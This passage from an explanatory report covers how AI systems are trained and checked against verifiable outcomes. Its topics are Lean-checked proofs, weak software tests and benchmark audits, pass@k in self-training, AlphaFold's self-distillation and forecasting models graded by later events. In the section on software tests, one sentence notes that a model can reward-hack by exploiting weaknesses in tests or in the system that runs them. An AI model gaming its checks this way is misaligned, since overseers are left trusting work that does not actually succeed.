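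Poor translation may also limit what AlphaProof learns. Even with 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved only 20% of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 73% in algebra and 76% in number theory. It may have had too few well-translated combinatorics problems to practise on, but combinatorics may also be harder to handle in Lean for other reasons.

A prover can help check a translation if a correct one already exists. To improve the translation model, DeepMind had AlphaProof try to prove that new translations were equivalent to versions written by experts. AlphaProof used little computing power for this, which is probably an advantage because any two true statements are logically equivalent. A powerful prover could therefore pass a bad translation by proving both statements separately.

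### The machine-checked proofs of 2026

By September 2026, AI systems could translate whole areas of mathematics into a form a computer can check and prove the theorems in them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. Dozens of Claude agents wrote the Lean version in 11 days.

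Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people only wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. AI agents stated and proved the other theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines of Lean.

Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true as written, and they caught several false ones. The reviews could miss errors, though. About an hour and a half before the proof was complete, an agent objected to a lemma that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer rechecked its reasoning and found that the lemma was false because it lacked a condition.

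Errors in intermediate statements can delay such a project, but they can't make its conclusion wrong. The agents cannot prove a false statement, and a statement that is too weak won't be enough to prove the next step. So people only need to check that the final statement, and any definitions it uses, match what they meant. A tool called comparator confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel also accepted the proof.

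Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator too. The code passed, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the project's blog.

Reusing the intermediate theorems takes more care, because the proof includes results named after mathematicians such as Ribet and Mazur, but only in the cases it needs. An assessment by Claude, which Anthropic includes, cites the project's own warning against treating these results as the general theorems.

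In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions, as Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The theorem is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP. It implies that no method can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a table of numbers, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the table's size. Researchers posed the question in the late 1970s, so the AI systems didn't choose it. The statement is harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because a reader also has to check the Lean definitions of a computation and of the number of operations it uses.

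A proof checker also does not test whether a theorem was worth proving. Lean accepts a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the Xena blog post, mathematicians learn essentially nothing from the new proof about the theorem itself, which they already believed. The proof's value is in showing that AI can formalise thousands of pages of research, which should help mathematicians find gaps in published arguments.

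AlphaProof's scheduler ranks problems by "interestingness", but a problem counts as interesting mostly when AlphaProof has made few attempts at it or solves it only some of the time. Hubert and colleagues describe giving AI a sense of mathematical taste as an open research question.

### What passing tests leaves open

Developers usually check software by running it. A model writes a program, and a second program runs it on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. The reward might be 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Absolute Zero, which set its own programming tasks, also got its rewards by running code. Tests are less reliable than proof checkers, but they are much easier to write than a complete formal description of what a program should do.

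For example, a model might write this function to decide whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a function meant to identify leap years returns True if the year is divisible by 4. It would pass three tests that check that 2023 gives False and that 2024 and 2000 give True. But it is wrong about 1900, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

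A correct function would earn the same reward, so training on these tests does not favour it. Adding random tests helps only slowly. The faulty function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so 100 randomly chosen years would still miss the error 47% of the time (0.9925^100). Testing the year 1900 would catch it, but whoever writes the tests has to know about the exception.

Tests also leave room for reward hacking, because a model can exploit weaknesses in the tests or in the system that runs them.

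### Maintainer reviews and test audits

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, then writes a change to the code, called a patch. According to the research group Epoch AI, two sets of tests check the patch. One set fails before the problem is fixed and should pass afterwards, and the other checks that existing features still work.

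METR, an AI evaluation organisation, asked four project maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, to find out whether passing patches are good enough to use. It published the results in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), where "PRs" are proposed changes to a project. Five models wrote the patches, for 95 problems in three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

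The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted in the past, and would have accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

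Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed cases, as with the leap-year function. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions, and the tests did not check either.

METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. METR also expects that better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

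The tests can also be faulty. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* gives an example from the original SWE-bench, where a test required a warning in exact words that the task never mentioned. The project's developers had settled the wording in a discussion that the model could not see. Professional developers screened the tasks for SWE-bench Verified to remove such cases, and Epoch AI later estimated that 5–10% of the remaining tasks were flawed.

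OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer gave useful information and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer inspection. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and experienced software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

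Some of the tests required details that the task did not specify, so they rejected correct programs. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete programs. The engineers chose weak coverage as the most common fault for 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Training that used such tests as the reward would penalise some correct programs and reinforce some incomplete ones.

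### Does checked training extend a model's reach?

Even a perfect check leaves open what a model gains from training on its checked outputs. It may learn to solve new problems, or it may only become more reliable on problems it could already solve. Researchers try to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, then

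pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A hypothetical model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After training, it solves A on 90% of attempts but never solves B. The table gives the model's average pass@k over the two problems.

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |

Training makes the model much better on a single attempt, but the original model solves more when it has 64 attempts.

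In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) found this pattern in a small Qwen3 model. Each task gave the model two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as a name, date or email address, and the model had to write a short program that made the same change. A program counted as correct only if it also worked on examples the model had not seen. In each of two rounds, the model wrote programs for new tasks and then trained on the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks the model solved in one of the training runs.

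| Tasks | Attempts | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 8 | 46.0 | 53.0 |
| Easier | 64 | 68.0 | 61.5 |
| Harder | 8 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Harder | 64 | 57.5 | 52.5 |

The original model also scored higher at 64 attempts in the other three training runs. The gains from training shrank quickly. Averaged over the four runs, the score at 8 attempts on the easier tasks rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second.

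The study also shows how often a few examples are not enough to identify the right program. Given 64 attempts, the original model found a program that fitted the two visible examples for 79% of the easier tasks, but it found one that also worked on the hidden examples for only 68%.

Strozzi tested one model on one kind of task, and the training could reinforce only solutions that the model had already found. But a broader study by Yue and colleagues, cited in the paper, found the same crossover in several families of models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual problems.

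On the other side, Strozzi cites ProRL, a study that trained a model for much longer on varied tasks. ProRL reported higher pass@k at every k tested and solutions to problems the original model had never solved. Strozzi objects that a score of zero can mean too few attempts. In the text experiment, the model had no successes on some types of task in samples of three to five, but it solved 5–38% of them in larger samples.

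Greater reliability alone is less able to explain proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before, such as VP ≠ VNP. Anthropic also reports that Claude found a new result about the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. Claude searched 54 papers to check that the result was new, two of the company's mathematicians examined it, and a Lean version passed comparator. These results show that AI systems can go beyond the proofs in their training data, but the models had also learned from human mathematics, so it is unclear how much of that ability came from training on checked outputs.

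AlphaProof allows a more direct comparison, because its developers tested versions from different stages of the same training. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not match this even with far more search. In Strozzi's experiment, by contrast, the original model overtook the trained one when given extra attempts.

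The length of the solutions may explain the difference. If a network gets each step of a ten-step proof right 10% of the time, it completes the proof once in 10 billion attempts. If training on shorter proofs raises the chance to 50% per step, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Training has only made the network more reliable at steps it could already find, but this brings the whole proof within practical reach. The programs in Strozzi's tasks had at most four main parts, so the original model could often find a correct one within 64 attempts.

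## Protein structure prediction trained partly on its own predictions

The laws of physics determine how a protein folds, just as the rules of Go determine the score of a finished game. A computer can calculate that score instantly, but accurately simulating all the forces in even a moderately large protein takes too much computation. Ground truth about a protein's shape therefore comes from laboratory measurements, which can take months or years. DeepMind supplemented the limited measurements by also training AlphaFold 2 on its own predictions.

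### Measuring a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, called its sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to find this structure by trial and error. If each residue in a chain of 100 could take three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47.

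Laboratories mostly use three methods to determine a protein's structure. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal from many copies of the protein and work out the atoms' positions from how it scatters X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies and combine images of them. In nuclear magnetic resonance, they work out which atoms are close together from how atomic nuclei respond to magnetic fields.

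Researchers deposit the resulting atomic coordinates in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank (PDB). *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) put the number of different proteins with measured structures at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences. Measured structures covered only 17% of the residues in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

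### How AlphaFold 2 used its own predictions

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and an alignment, a table that lines up related sequences from other organisms. The alignment contains clues about which residues touch. If a mutation changes one of two touching residues, the protein may work badly until the other changes to fit. Over millions of years, the two residues therefore tend to change together, so their columns in the table are correlated.

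DeepMind trained the system in four steps:

1. Train a network on measured structures from the PDB.
2. Use it to predict structures for 355,993 sequences from a database called Uniclust30.
3. Mark the parts of each prediction in which the network has little confidence, so that training ignores them.
4. Train a new network of the same design from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the predictions and 25% from the PDB.

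Researchers call this self-distillation. According to the blog post *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, which summarises the paper's supplement, DeepMind started with 6.3 million sequences, removed similar ones, and kept those of moderate length that had at least 200 related sequences. The predictions therefore covered proteins for which the network had plenty of evidence. The first stage of training used about 10 million examples, so each predicted structure came up about 21 times on average.

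The confidence filter worked on single residues. For any two residues, the network gives a probability to each possible range of distances between them. The filter compared these probabilities with typical ones for two residues equally far apart along the chain, which DeepMind had calculated from 1,000 random sequences:

confidence of a residue = average over nearby residues of Σ r log(r / p)

Here p is the network's probability for a distance range, r is the typical probability, and the sum runs over all the ranges. The score is zero if the network's probabilities match the typical ones. If the typical probabilities are spread evenly over four ranges and the network gives 97% to one range and 1% to each of the others, that pair contributes about 2.08. Training ignored residues with an average score below 0.5.

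Jumper and colleagues tested self-distillation on 87 protein domains (parts that fold as a unit) and 2,261 chains with little resemblance to known structures. They report that the method considerably improved accuracy, although a network trained only on measured structures was already highly accurate.

### Why the predictions were useful training data

Nobody had measured the shapes of the 355,993 proteins, but laboratories had read their sequences and those of their relatives, which carry information about shape from outside the model. When DeepMind removed two large sequence databases from AlphaFold 2's searches, the model's average score on a 100-point scale of structural accuracy fell by 6.1 points. The experiment changed the alignments of related sequences used for prediction, not for training, but it shows how much the network relies on them.

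Self-distillation also gave the second network a harder task than the first. The first network used the full alignment, while the second had to reach the same structure from only a sample of it, and often from only part of the chain. Similarly, a model can work out products by long multiplication and then learn to give them in one step.

The confidence filter depended on measurements too, because the network had learned to predict distances from PDB structures. AlphaFold 2 gives each residue a second confidence score, called pLDDT, which predicts how well its distances to nearby residues will match a measured structure. Each distance is checked against tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and its score is the share of tolerances it meets. A distance off by 1.5 ångströms meets two of the four and scores 50%.

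On 10,795 chains newer than the training data, the average relation was

measured accuracy = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A pLDDT of 90 corresponded to an average accuracy of about 88.6. The correlation between pLDDT and accuracy was 0.76, so the score is a good guide on average but can be wrong about a particular protein.

Other developers have used pLDDT to select training data. *NeoaPred* describes a system for predicting how protein fragments sit in the immune-system molecules that display them. Its developers predicted 48,930 structures and kept the 7,860 with scores of at least 92.

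In the majority-vote experiments on mathematics, models became more confident as they became less accurate. AlphaFold 2 had better protection against this, because a quarter of its examples still came from measurements and the second network was trained from scratch. DeepMind also took the predictions from a single earlier version of the model, so AlphaFold 2's success doesn't show that repeating the cycle many times would be safe.

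### Blind tests against unpublished structures

A self-trained network has to be checked against measured structures, because agreement with its own earlier predictions is no evidence that it is right. The main outside test is the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have determined but not yet released, and the organisers publish only the sequences. Research groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures.

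Keeping the answers secret matters even when researchers are careful. Before CASP, they usually tested methods on published structures, which risked biasing predictions towards the known answers, as *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes.

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. The error is the root-mean-square distance between matching points on the predicted and measured backbones, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of residues. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold 2's accuracy reflects the whole system, including its network design, so it doesn't show how much self-distillation contributed.

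AlphaFold 2 was also accurate on structures that laboratories released after its training data ended. On 3,144 chains without a close match in the training data, its median error was 1.46 ångströms.

### Choosing which predictions to learn from

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and smaller molecules. It starts from randomly placed atoms and repeatedly removes noise from their positions until a structure remains (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*). This method tends to produce neat, compact shapes even for a protein's disordered regions, which have no fixed shape.

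Measured structures do little to correct this mistake. Atoms in a disordered region usually move too much to show up clearly in a measurement, so the PDB entry leaves them out. One large complex shown in the paper has 1,854 such missing residues.

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for protein complexes that represents disordered regions as long, ribbon-like loops. According to *SSL for Co-Folding Part 2*, these predictions covered roughly 14,000 to 25,000 PDB proteins with missing residues. AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar loops, which greatly reduced the false structure it predicted in disordered regions.

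A disordered region has no single correct shape, so the loops aren't accurate in the usual sense, but they were useful because nobody would mistake them for a folded protein. The older model was therefore the better source of examples for these regions, even though it is less accurate overall. Ranking the two models by average accuracy would not have revealed this. The developers had to know what disordered regions are like and notice which model represented them better. AlphaFold 3 still predicts structure that isn't there in some of these regions, though it usually gives those parts very low confidence.

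The blog post also reports that AlphaFold 3 was trained to produce confidence scores using only measured structures. To learn how wrong a prediction is, a network needs to compare it with the true structure. If the comparison used an older network's prediction instead, the new network would learn to be confident wherever the two agreed, including on shared mistakes.

Later systems have used far more predicted data. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) reports that anyone can download predictions for over 214 million sequences. ByteDance trained the model in *SeedFold* (2025) on about 26 million AlphaFold 2 predictions and 180,540 measured structures. Half of the training examples came from each group, so on average a measured structure appeared about 146 times as often as a predicted one.

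ByteDance needed so many predictions partly because of a change in network design. AlphaFold 2's structure module has some geometric facts built in, such as the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. SeedFold, like AlphaFold 3, uses a more general network that has to learn these facts from examples. The predictions passed on to SeedFold some of what AlphaFold 2's designers had built in. SeedFold outperformed AlphaFold 3 on most protein tasks in the FoldBench benchmark.

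*SSL for Co-Folding Part 2* reports that accuracy within single proteins fell immediately when ByteDance removed predicted structures partway through training. The developers of Boltz-1, another model, chose to use only measured structures for the last 15,000 training steps, so the best time to stop using predictions is unsettled.

### Proteins that switch between folds

Some proteins have two stable folds and switch between them, sometimes in response to a signal in the cell. Part of the chain may change from a helix to a flat sheet. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* reports that AlphaFold 2, with standard settings, tends to predict only the dominant fold. This is consistent with Jumper and colleagues' description of AlphaFold 2 as trained to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB.

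Self-distillation is unlikely to add a protein's alternative fold if the first network missed it. If that network confidently predicts the dominant fold, the filter keeps the prediction and the next network trains on it as the only answer. The alternative fold has to come from another source.

In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3 on fold-switching proteins for which laboratories had measured both folds. Even with more than 280,000 predictions combined, the systems succeeded for only 35% of the proteins that were probably in their training data. The researchers concluded that some of the successes came from memorised structures, not from anything the networks had learned about the energy of different folds.

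Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested the role of memory more directly. They used CFold, which has AlphaFold 2's design but trained on fewer measured structures, to test eight fold-switching proteins from six families on alternative folds that CFold had not trained on. They attribute some of AlphaFold 2's successes to its training set. Neither study isolates the effect of self-distillation, so it is unclear whether training on predictions makes the problem worse or merely fails to solve it.

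Researchers can sometimes get AlphaFold 2 to predict a second fold by giving it fewer related sequences, which weakens the evidence for the dominant fold. But with fewer than about 30 sequences, its predictions often become less accurate in general.

Newer models had not solved this problem by early 2026. A July 2025 review, *Fold-switching proteins*, reports that AlphaFold 3 and several other systems fail to predict both folds consistently. They can miss the second fold even when the alignment contains clear evidence for it, so the problem arises partly because they don't use information they already receive. A January 2026 review, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, which also discusses newer models such as Boltz-2 and Chai-1, finds that deep-learning models still tend to predict a single dominant shape.

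Smaller changes of shape also lead to errors. Cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction, is open on its own and closes when certain drug molecules bind to it. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without these molecules, including in ten separate predictions of the protein on its own.

Physical simulation could in principle find a second fold without a new measurement, just as a search program found the rings that KataGo misjudged. But according to the July 2025 review, simulating even one switch between folds takes too much computing power unless researchers already know both shapes. Boltz-2's training data included simulations of moving proteins, which is one way to show a network more than one shape per sequence.

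### Mutations and unfamiliar complexes

A single mutation can have large effects but barely change AlphaFold 2's input. In sickle-cell disease, one changed residue in a haemoglobin chain makes the molecules stick together in long fibres, although each molecule keeps nearly the same fold. Even a perfect prediction of a single molecule's shape would not show that the molecules form fibres. The altered chain also has almost the same related sequences as the normal one, so the alignment contains little evidence of the difference. AlphaFold 2 was also trained to recover residues that had been randomly changed in the alignment, which helps it learn evolutionary patterns but may make it less sensitive to unusual residues.

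Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with different proteins in a complex. AlphaFold 3 predicts whole complexes, but it is still particularly weak on antibodies bound to their targets. Its developers usually ran the model from five random starting points and kept the prediction with the highest confidence. For antibodies, results were still improving at 1,000 starting points. The model therefore gave its highest confidence to some good predictions that it seldom produced, which is a positive generation–verification gap.

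Software can detect some errors in a predicted structure without a laboratory experiment, including overlapping atoms and molecules with the wrong handedness. Many molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted the wrong one in 4.4% of cases on a benchmark of proteins bound to small molecules, even though its input specified the correct form. A structure that passes both checks can still have the wrong fold, which only a measurement will reveal.

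In 2022, CASP extended its blind tests to some of these harder cases, as *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* describes. It added trial categories for RNA, proteins bound to small molecules, and sets of alternative shapes. DeepMind later ran AlphaFold 3 on ten of the RNA structures from that round. AlphaFold 3 did better on average than the best AI entry but not as well as the best entry that had help from human experts.

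## Forecasting models graded by what later happened

A protein has a shape before any laboratory measures it, but next month's election has no result yet. No training set can contain that result, and a model can't deduce it from fixed rules as it could a consequence of the rules of Go. After the election, though, anyone can look up the result, and the model had no part in producing it. Several research groups now train language models on outcomes of this kind, using a loop with four steps:

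1. A program picks a date and a question about a later event, such as "Will the central bank cut interest rates in March?"
2. The model reads material published by that date, reasons about the question and gives a probability. It usually does this several times.
3. Once the event is over, a resolver (a program, a person or another model) looks up what happened.
4. Training makes the reasoning behind the better-scoring forecasts more probable.

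### Scores that reward honesty

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so the reward has to grade the probability itself. The most common grade, according to Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, is the Brier score, the average over many questions of

penalty = (o − p)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

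If the true chance of the event is q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The best strategy is therefore to report the true chance. The table shows this for an event with a 70% chance.

| Forecast | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty |
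|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Not every reasonable-looking penalty has this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the honest forecast does best on average. The log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, is also strictly proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

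Researchers also measure calibration. They sort forecasts into ten bins by probability and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. If a model assigns an 80% probability to each of a hundred events and 60 of them happen, the gap is 20 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, is the expected calibration error. A low error doesn't make a forecaster useful. If half of all events happen, always forecasting 50% gives perfect calibration but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

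### Training on old news

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, economics and company decisions. The questions, which an automated pipeline wrote from news articles, had forecast dates between July 2024 and January 2025. The events were already over when training began, but the model could read only articles published by each forecast date. Gemini 2.5 Flash determined the outcomes from later news. It never saw the forecasts and did not change during training. The model made four forecasts per question, and the reward was the log score.

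The researchers then tested the model on 500 later questions from their own pipeline and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website.

| Model | Brier, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier, own questions | Calibration error, own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
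| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters. Taking the median of seven forecasts made without the training helped little, as one would expect if the forecasts shared the same errors.

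The untrained model, however, did hardly better than answering 50% every time. Its calibration error suggests that overconfidence was the reason, since forecasts that are far too confident can score badly even when the model has useful information. Much of the gain may come from correcting this overconfidence. Qwen3-235B had nearly as large a calibration error, so the comparison doesn't show that the smaller model had better information about the events.

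All four researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers a platform for generating such training data, so they have an interest in the result. They have released the model and the questions, which lets others check the result.

### Waiting for the answers

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, trained models on events that had not happened yet. At eight each evening, their system gave a model 500 questions drawn from 72 websites and due to resolve the next day. One was whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F on a given date. The model had to search the web at least once before answering, and the system stored its searches, reasoning and forecast. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, filled in the rewards (the negative of the Brier penalty) and updated the model.

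Three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were trained this way for eight days. Their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration on the same 500 questions generally improved from day to day. The models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical questions, which the training had not included.

Part of this improvement may come from copying prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, because the models could look those prices up. If a share that pays a dollar when an event happens costs 70 cents, the bettors put the chance at about 70%. A model that learns to look up and repeat this price will score well without learning to forecast. Han and colleagues allowed access to the markets because other forecasting systems do, and they leave its effect as an open question.

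Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, used each event's outcome to grade several forecasts. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on an average of about four dates. On each date, it searched the news published by then and gave a probability to every possible outcome.

When an event has several possible outcomes, the Brier score sums the squared errors across all of them and can reach 2. Training lowered the score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626, close to the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same tools. Giving every outcome an equal probability scored 0.771. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, lowering the score by 0.072, compared with 0.017 for forecasts made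 in the last three days.

Ye and colleagues tested what the model had learned by saving the articles that the trained and untrained models had found and having several models forecast from each set. Switching to the trained model's articles improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one did better by about 0.06. Training had therefore improved the model's search for evidence a little and its ability to turn evidence into probabilities much more. The trained model's log score was still worse than the crowd's.

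### A reward adjustment that causes overconfidence

Many reinforcement learning programs adjust rewards by subtracting the average reward of all attempts at the same question, then dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much those rewards vary. Of these two steps, only the division is harmful in forecasting.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 75% and 85%. If the event happens, the 85% forecast scores better by 0.04. If it doesn't, the 75% forecast scores better by 0.16. The larger difference occurs only one time in five, so the two cancel (0.8 × 0.04 = 0.2 × 0.16), and on average training leaves the model at 80%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the two scores makes the differences the same size. The 85% forecast still scores better four times out of five, but the times it scores worse no longer count for more, so training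 pushes the model to 85% and beyond.

Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that this adjustment can cause overconfidence on yes-or-no questions, and Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to several outcomes. With a large group of forecasts, training no longer aims at the true probabilities but at

target for outcome k ∝ true probability of k / standard deviation of the rewards when k happens

leaving out a small constant. Depending on the standard deviations, this can make forecasts too extreme, too even or simply lopsided.

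In their experiments, the division made forecasts too extreme. Both the Brier score and the log score got worse, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Sharpening can occur even when every forecast is graded against real outcomes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the average without dividing.

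### One noisy bit per question

A yes-or-no outcome carries at most one bit of information, and luck strongly affects what a model learns from it. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 100% scores better than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The 70% forecast is better only on average. Its expected penalty is 0.01 lower than that of an 80% forecast, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the expected advantage to reach twice its standard error.

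Levy tested how much this noise hinders training. The experiment used school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage. One copy of a small Qwen model learned from the exact answers, a second learned only from one toss per problem of a coin weighted by the answer, and a third earned rewards only for using the right format. The coin-toss model ended up closer to the exact-answer model in one run, but closer to the format-only model in another run with different tosses. Two runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the difference between them shows how much the result can depend on luck.

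Market prices are a less noisy label than outcomes, and they are available before the event. Levy trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on prices from Polymarket's 512 busiest questions, and its forecasts came closer to market prices than those of the much larger Claude Sonnet 3.5. But training on prices replaces the outcome with a crowd's opinion, so the model also learns the crowd's mistakes, which a test against prices cannot reveal.

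### Delay and leaked answers

FutureWorld asks only about the next day, so its questions can be graded quickly. A question about the next decade would take a decade to grade, and by then the model would be long out of date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that researchers who study forecasting also concentrate on short-term questions, because nobody wants to wait fifty years for an experiment to finish. Good results on next month's events are therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050.

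Training on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but the answers already exist and can leak to the model. Its pretraining text may include them if that text is more recent than the developers believed, or an article with the wrong date may reveal them. Training would then reward the model for repeating the answer, and the same leak in a test would make this look like forecasting skill.

Turtel and colleagues excluded articles without clear dates and used only events that resolved after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. Ye and colleagues guarded more strongly against memorised answers by training only on events that came after the model's public release, but they still had to rely on the dates of the articles the model searched. A live system such as FutureWorld avoids both problems because its questions are about events that haven't happened yet, such as tomorrow's temperature.

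### Rare events and untested alternatives

Models learn little about rare events from outcomes. If each of Turtel and colleagues' 5,120 training questions had concerned an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance, about five of the events would have happened. The Brier score also penalizes errors in small probabilities very little. Forecasting 0% for an event with a 1% chance adds only 0.0001 to the average penalty. Misjudging the rare rings in Go similarly had little effect on KataGo's training. The log score penalizes such errors more heavily, but Turtel and colleagues limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so their model couldn't forecast a chance below 0.1%.

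Related events make the shortage worse. According to the Astral Codex Ten post, leading forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are a set of famous mathematical questions. AI then solved one. That alone can't show the forecast was wrong, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, but these errors may share one cause. If so, they are much weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated errors.

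Some questions never get an outcome. A government that wants to know how cutting the police budget would affect crime will see only the results of the choice it makes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, an open strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see both outcomes, although only for the game.

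### Is the supervision free?

Turtel and colleagues begin their paper by claiming that "Time creates free supervision". Nobody had to label their 5,120 questions by hand. Newspapers, weather services and stock exchanges record what happens for their own reasons, and a developer can use those records at little cost. Han and colleagues ran their experiments on only two graphics processors.

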